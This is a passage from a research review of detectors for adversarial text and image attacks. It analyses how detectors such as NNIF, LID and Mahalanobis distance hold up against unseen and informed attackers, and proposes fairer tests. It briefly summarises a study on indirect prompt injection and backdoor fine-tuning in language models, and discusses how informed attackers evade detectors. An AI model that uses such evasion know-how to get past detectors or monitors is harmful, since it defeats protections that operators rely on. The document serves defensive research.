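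These differences cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because they are the same for both attacks on a given task. Replacing the character attack with the word attack raises the separability of influential examples by 0.094 on reviews but lowers it by 0.080 on inference pairs. These two changes differ by almost six standard errors, even using the overly cautious standard errors of the reported test. A disadvantage that affected all inference pairs equally would lower both MultiNLI figures but would not reverse the order of the attacks.

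One possible explanation is that the two attacks change labels in different ways on MultiNLI. If word replacements mostly exchanged "entailment" and "neutral", and the target model's representations of those classes overlap, the lists would be harder to separate. Breaking down the results by original and predicted label would test this. Another possibility is that replacing a word often ruins the relation between premise and hypothesis, as in the altered hypothesis about "shopping words in a temporary dictionary". Such a pair may have no correct label, and its influential examples may have little in common. Asking people to relabel the altered pairs would test this second explanation.

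Results on other datasets provide some evidence that inference itself makes detection difficult. DIST, the distance-based detector of Yin and colleagues, did much better on AG News than on SNLI, an inference dataset. AG News has short texts and four classes, so neither short texts nor having more than two classes can fully explain poor detection. Mismatched test data cannot fully explain it either, because SNLI's training and test pairs come from the same source. These results concern distances rather than influence, so they do not show which of the two matters more in inference.

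### The four proposed properties

The text evidence bears unevenly on the four properties that Ma and colleagues collected from work on images.

Adversarial subspaces have been described as regions of low probability. The separability experiment compares the positions of training examples but does not estimate how densely they surround a text, so it does not test this description. Density-based detectors such as RDE estimate density, and they usually assign lower values to attacked texts than to normal ones. But many attacked texts lie near a decision boundary, where unaltered texts may also have low density.

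No experiment on text tests whether adversarial subspaces are contiguous and have many dimensions. The closest evidence comes from RS&V, a detector that replaces random words with synonyms. Its success shows that many attacked texts regain their correct label after these replacements, so the regions around them may be narrow in at least some directions. Testing this directly would require moving an adversarial text's representation slightly in many independent directions, passing each result through the remaining layers, and recording how often the wrong label persists.

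Nguyen and Luu provide the most direct evidence that adversarial texts lie off the data submanifold. Their defence learns what normal representations look like and replaces each incoming representation t with the most similar one it can generate:

t̂ = G(z*, c), where z* minimises ‖G(z, c) − t‖.

G is a generative network trained on the representations of normal texts, c selects one of several separate submanifolds, and z specifies a position on it. The program draws random values of z and keeps the best. If attacks push texts off the submanifold, this step should partly undo the damage. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

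| Texts | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, with defence | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.39 | 94.29 | 27.9 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 92.15 | 92.17 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| Yelp | 95.28 | 95.24 | 10.5 | 40.9 |

The defence helps considerably with almost no loss on unaltered texts, which fits the hypothesis. But some of the gain may come from the random draws instead of the projection. The draws probably make the model's output vary between queries, which would hinder an attack that compares outputs to choose its next word. At least half the texts are still misclassified under attack, and some of these may lie on the submanifold. Nguyen and Luu acknowledge that researchers have found such adversarial examples among images, where they amount to ordinary classification errors. None of the three datasets involves inference.

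*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds a detector on the same hypothesis. It assumes that a language model trained to fill in hidden words has learned the submanifold of normal text and will respond differently to texts off it. A working detector would be consistent with the hypothesis, but it could also succeed just by detecting unlikely words.

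The remaining property is that an adversarial subspace has a different class distribution from the nearest data submanifold. The separability experiment is most directly relevant to this property. On reviews, the altered text's influential examples occupy a different area from the original's, while the two texts' neighbours are hard to tell apart. We would expect this if the altered text stayed near its original but received a different label. The neighbours' class labels would settle the question, but Tonni and Dras do not report them.

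The neighbour results also raise a difficulty for Ma and colleagues' account. They expect an adversarial example, unlike a normal one, to have neighbours from several submanifolds. If so, its neighbours should look different from those of the original example. The two sets of neighbours might still look alike if the original was already close to the boundary and had neighbours from more than one class.

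### Geometry in larger language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studies the shape of whole collections of representations using persistent homology. This method connects points at gradually increasing distances and records when clusters and loops appear and disappear. A feature that lasts over a wide range of distances is a large-scale part of the shape.

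Researchers examined six language models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, under two kinds of attack. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, and backdoor fine-tuning trains the model to misbehave. In both cases, adversarial inputs replaced many small, compact features with fewer, larger ones, and the change appeared in early layers.

Because two such different attacks share this pattern, some geometric effects may not depend on the details of an attack. But neither attack resembles a small edit that preserves a text's meaning, and one of them changes the model itself. The study also describes the shape of a group of inputs, not where a single adversarial text lies relative to its original. No study seems to have compared the geometry of adversarial text between sentiment and inference tasks under otherwise equal conditions.

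### Separating task type from the confounds

Such a comparison could use four tasks that vary the number of classes independently of the kind of judgement.

| | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single text | Positive or negative | Positive, neutral or negative |
| Judging the relation between two texts | Entailment or not | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |

Each target model would train on 20,000 examples, so that a sample of 6,000 always covered 30% of them. The texts would have similar lengths, and the test texts would come from the same sources as the training texts. Researchers could stop training every model at the same accuracy. They would also need to let every attack change the same share of words and continue until the model gave the wrong label with the same confidence. If the results then differed mainly between the columns, the cause would be the number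 of classes, and if they differed mainly between the rows, it would be the kind of judgement.

MultiNLI would allow an even stricter comparison because it records the genre of each pair, such as fiction or travel writing. One copy of BERT could learn to classify inference and another to classify three of the genres, both on the same texts. The tasks would have the same number of classes, text lengths and sources, so any remaining difference would be much easier to attribute to the task. Genre can often be recognised from individual words, whereas inference depends on how the two sentences relate.

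For each normal and adversarial text, the experiment should record how many helpful examples are also near neighbours in the full representation space, how far away they are, and which classes they belong to. It should include unaltered texts with different labels, and texts with harmless edits that leave the label unchanged. Repeating the experiment with several newly trained target models would show whether the differences between tasks exceed those between training runs.

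## Unseen attacks and informed attackers

Most of the trained detectors in the earlier comparisons were trained and tested on the same attack. In use, a detector would also face attacks missing from its training data, such as synonym replacements when it was trained only on misspellings. It might also face an informed attacker, who knows that a detector is in use and how it works. These situations need separate tests because an unseen attack may evade a detector by accident, while an informed attacker tries to evade it. Good results on unseen attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would withstand an informed attacker.

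### Detectors trained on a different attack

Drenkow (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, argues that attackers' strategies vary widely, so a classifier trained to separate normal from adversarial inputs is biased towards the attacks in its training data. Cohen and colleagues measured this bias on images by training each detector on the one-step gradient attack and testing it on five others. For CIFAR-10 photographs altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUC was 0.990 for NNIF, 0.977 for LID, 0.968 for DkNN and 0.896 for Mahalanobis distance. On all three datasets, NNIF did best against every unseen attack except the one that changes the pixels with the most effect.

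These figures come from detectors that use only the last hidden layer, whereas NNIF's main results against known attacks use all layers. Cohen and colleagues also report transfer results for all layers, in which NNIF no longer leads on CIFAR-10. The table averages the AUC over the five attacks.

| Detector | Last layer, trained on the tested attack | Last layer, trained on one-step attack | All layers, trained on the tested attack | All layers, trained on one-step attack |
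|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.920 | 0.910 | – | – |
| LID | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.849 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.941 | 0.888 | 0.955 | 0.840 |
| NNIF | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.983 | 0.817 |

With all layers, NNIF is the best detector against attacks it was trained on and the worst against unseen ones. This is probably because the one-step attack leaves strong traces in the early layers, and the logistic regression learns to rely on these traces, which subtler attacks do not produce. On CIFAR-100, however, NNIF with all layers still leads against four of the five unseen attacks. The ranking of the other detectors also varies. Mahalanobis distance clearly beat LID on Carlini–Wagner images in the transfer test by Lee and colleagues, which also used all layers, but here LID scores higher, at 0.917 to 0.852.

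The last-layer results for LID and Mahalanobis distance have a simpler explanation. Each detector has only one score per image there, and a logistic regression can only rescale it or reverse its sign. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the images or the AUC, so the training attack can matter only through the settings chosen for it. For LID, the chosen number of neighbours was 18 for the one-step attack and three others, and the AUCs for those three match to the last digit. The AUC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.970 to 0.896 on Carlini–Wagner images because the detector added 20 times the amount of input noise that suited that attack.

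Tonni and Dras left out the input noise, so their text version cannot lose accuracy in that way. But their feature ensemble has trained weights for several layers and could become too specialised. Their NNIF detector uses one layer but has 2,000 features, ten times as many as the last-layer image detector trained on the one-step attack, so NNIF's good transfer on images may not carry over to text.

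### The limits of LID

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied how confident the network had to be in the wrong answer before an attack stopped. They attacked 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained some LID detectors only on examples with the same required confidence as the test examples, and others on a mixture of five confidence levels. The table gives results for the photographs, with the required confidence on the researchers' scale from 0 to 40.

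| Attack | Required confidence | AUC, same confidence | Caught, same confidence | AUC, mixture | Caught, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0.991 | 89.2% | 0.842 | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 0.832 | 43.2% | 0.822 | 42.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40 | 0.829 | 40.4% | 0.821 | 41.7% |
| Elastic-net | 0 | 0.822 | 42.9% | 0.830 | 42.9% |
| Elastic-net | 20 | 0.871 | 46.9% | 0.837 | 43.3% |
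| Elastic-net | 40 | 0.829 | 41.3% | 0.834 | 43.1% |

The near-perfect result in the first row comes from the setting that Ma and colleagues tested when they introduced the detector. At higher confidence, LID misses more than half the attacks even after training on the same kind of example. Training on the mixture does not help, and the near-perfect result disappears. If attacks of different strength change the layers' LID scores in different ways, a single weighted sum cannot fit them all.

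The low catch rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An AUC of 0.83 is well above guessing, so the detector's threshold must have been strict. The threshold may have been strict because LID detectors train on two non-adversarial images, one clean and one noisy, for each adversarial one. Lu and colleagues don't report how many normal images the detectors flagged, so it is unclear how many more a looser threshold would flag.

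They also tested LID on adversarial images made on a different network. LID flagged only 1.0% of the photographs from the weakest Carlini–Wagner attack, but 96.3% of that attack's photographs did not fool the target network. It is fairer to count only the images that did. The published rates imply that LID caught almost none of these at the attack's lowest confidence setting, and about 38% of the photographs and 35% of the digits at the highest. Even the highest rates are poor, which matters for text because an attacker without access to the target model might prepare examples on another one.

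Text attacks also vary in how confident the model is in its wrong label. Yin and colleagues created far-boundary examples by continuing the attack after the label changed, and these were harder to detect with the density estimator RDE. There seems to be no such test of LID on text.

### Transfer between misspellings and replaced words

Tonni and Dras praise representation-space detectors because the same method can apply to different types of attack, but they trained a separate classifier for each attack. There seem to be no published results for NNIF, LID or Mahalanobis-distance detectors trained on misspellings and tested on replaced words, or the reverse.

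The closest evidence comes from Tuck and Verma's detector GPS, which transferred well from TextFooler's synonyms to misspellings but poorly from misspellings to BERT-Attack's word replacements. Misspellings may change a text's representation more than synonyms do, in which case a detector trained on synonyms would also catch misspellings, but one trained on misspellings would miss synonyms. However, the two tests used different word attacks, and BERT-Attack was the hardest of the three attacks to detect even when GPS had trained on it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) notes that WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn, was also shown to transfer from one attack to others.

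Tonni and Dras did not test NNIF on an attack it wasn't trained on, but doing so would take almost no extra computing time. They already had to calculate the influence scores, which take up nearly all the computing time, for both attacks. They would only need to fit the logistic regression to the texts from one attack and apply it to those from the other.

Detectors that need no attacked texts for training, such as RDE and RS&V, avoid this bias. They can still detect some attacks much better than others, as LAROUSSE's false-alarm rates showed.

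### A test by the detector's own developers

In this literature, only Cohen and colleagues have tested NNIF against an informed attacker, one who knew the detection method and the training data but not the detector's learned weights. On CIFAR-10, NNIF's accuracy fell from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that the detector is robust.

The results for the other two datasets are less reassuring. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and the second is for the informed one. The last column gives the estimated share of all attempted attacks that both changed the label and escaped NNIF, assuming that the detector's errors were equally common on normal and adversarial images.

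| Dataset | Attacks that changed the label | Accuracy, Mahalanobis | Accuracy, NNIF | Attacks that also escaped NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% → 86.3% | 90.70% → 92.29% | 91.95% → 90.81% | 7.6% → 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.9% → 99.1% | 64.16% → 51.98% | 85.42% → 91.15% | 14.4% → 8.8% |
| SVHN | 95.7% → 46.0% | 93.24% → 77.23% | 94.65% → 75.21% | 5.1% → 11.4% |

NNIF's accuracy fell by 19 points on the house numbers of SVHN. Cohen and colleagues suggest this happened because the informed attack changed fewer than half the labels, leaving only the hardest cases for the detector. That may explain the drop, but the attacker still did better overall, succeeding in about twice as many attempts as before by the estimate in the last column.

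On CIFAR-100, the informed attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one, which shows that the test was too weak. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the informed attack tested was far from the best one available.

Cohen and colleagues explain this by noting that the attack took account of only some of the detector's features. It also targeted only the last layer. When they ran the CIFAR-100 test on a version of NNIF restricted to the features the attack addressed, accuracy fell from 74.09% to 65.48%. Their appendix nevertheless describes this version as always robust.

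They may also have retrained the detector on the informed attack's images, since they list the attack's success rate on the validation images normally used for training. If so, the attack was tested against a detector already trained on it. A test that covers only part of a detector can reveal a weakness but can't establish general robustness. This test shows that one reasonable attack gained little on CIFAR-10.

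### Mahalanobis distance in 2026

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) reported a much larger failure for Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 100% of altered images when the attacker ignored it and 0% when the attacker took it into account. At least 99% of the informed attacks still succeeded. Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help, because a second detector fitted to different data also flagged nothing. Versions with a separate covariance matrix for each class failed too.

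However, Borji changed the images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network kept its original, correct label. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the change must be small and the label must become wrong, so an informed attacker has less freedom. Borji did test ordinary adversarial images, and the detector caught 98% of them at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the attacker in that test didn't know about the detector. The study shows that a perfect detection rate can vanish once the attacker knows about the detector, but not how far the rate would fall for ordinary adversarial images or for text.

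### Does discrete text protect a detector?

Attackers cannot follow gradients smoothly from one word to another, as they can between pixel values in an image. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) adds that even the distance between two sentences has no clear definition. Changing a word makes the text's representation jump, so an attacker may be unable to place it exactly where it fools both the classifier and the detector.

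Each added condition also leaves an attack fewer substitutes to choose from, which is why attacks became weaker when Mozes and colleagues restricted them to words that would evade FGWS.

Cohen and colleagues argue that NNIF is harder to attack because neighbour ranks have no usable gradient, but this gives little protection against text attacks that don't need gradients. The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, for example, uses only the model's outputs, and it could in principle use a detector's output too.

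In the experiment closest to an informed attack on a text detector, Wang and colleagues let the genetic search query the whole defended system. FGWS barely raised accuracy under this attack, so the discreteness of text did not protect that detector, whereas RS&V remained effective. An attacker may also try to cause false alarms instead of avoiding detection. Rusert found that such attacks lowered the accuracy of three text detectors by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and dataset.

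The discreteness of text probably protects short texts more than long ones. Suppose every word has four usable synonyms. A nine-word hypothesis with at most two changed words has only 612 altered versions, and perhaps none of them both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. A 262-word film review with ten changed words has more than 10²³ altered versions. If so, the detectors' high accuracy on reviews would be less secure against an informed attacker than their lower accuracy on inference pairs.

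NNIF's slowness gives it an accidental advantage against informed attackers. At the speed estimated earlier, it needs about six minutes per text, so checking the roughly 1,200 variants in one full run of the genetic search would take five days. But the same delay would make the detector impractical for its owner.

### What a fair test would measure

Tonni and Dras ran no informed-attacker test, so their 100% accuracy on misspelt reviews applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about NNIF. A fair test would first limit what the attacker may change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, requires such limits before any comparison, because an attacker without them could rewrite the text entirely. In tests of Nguyen and Luu's defence, for example, VinAI limited the share of words changed, allowed at most 50 candidate replacements for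 each word, and required a minimum similarity to the original. A fair test would also confirm that the altered texts keep their original label.

The main result should be the share of all attempted attacks that change the label and escape the detector, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Accuracy measured only on successful attacks can mislead, as it does in the SVHN results. The test should report this share and the number of queries needed for both an ordinary attacker and an informed one under the same limits. If the informed attacker does worse, the informed attack needs improving before anyone draws a conclusion about the detector.

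Researchers with no stake in the detector should design an informed attack that targets every part of it. For NNIF on text, they could start with a small sample of reviews and inference pairs, since even a few hundred texts would reveal a collapse like the one in Borji's study.
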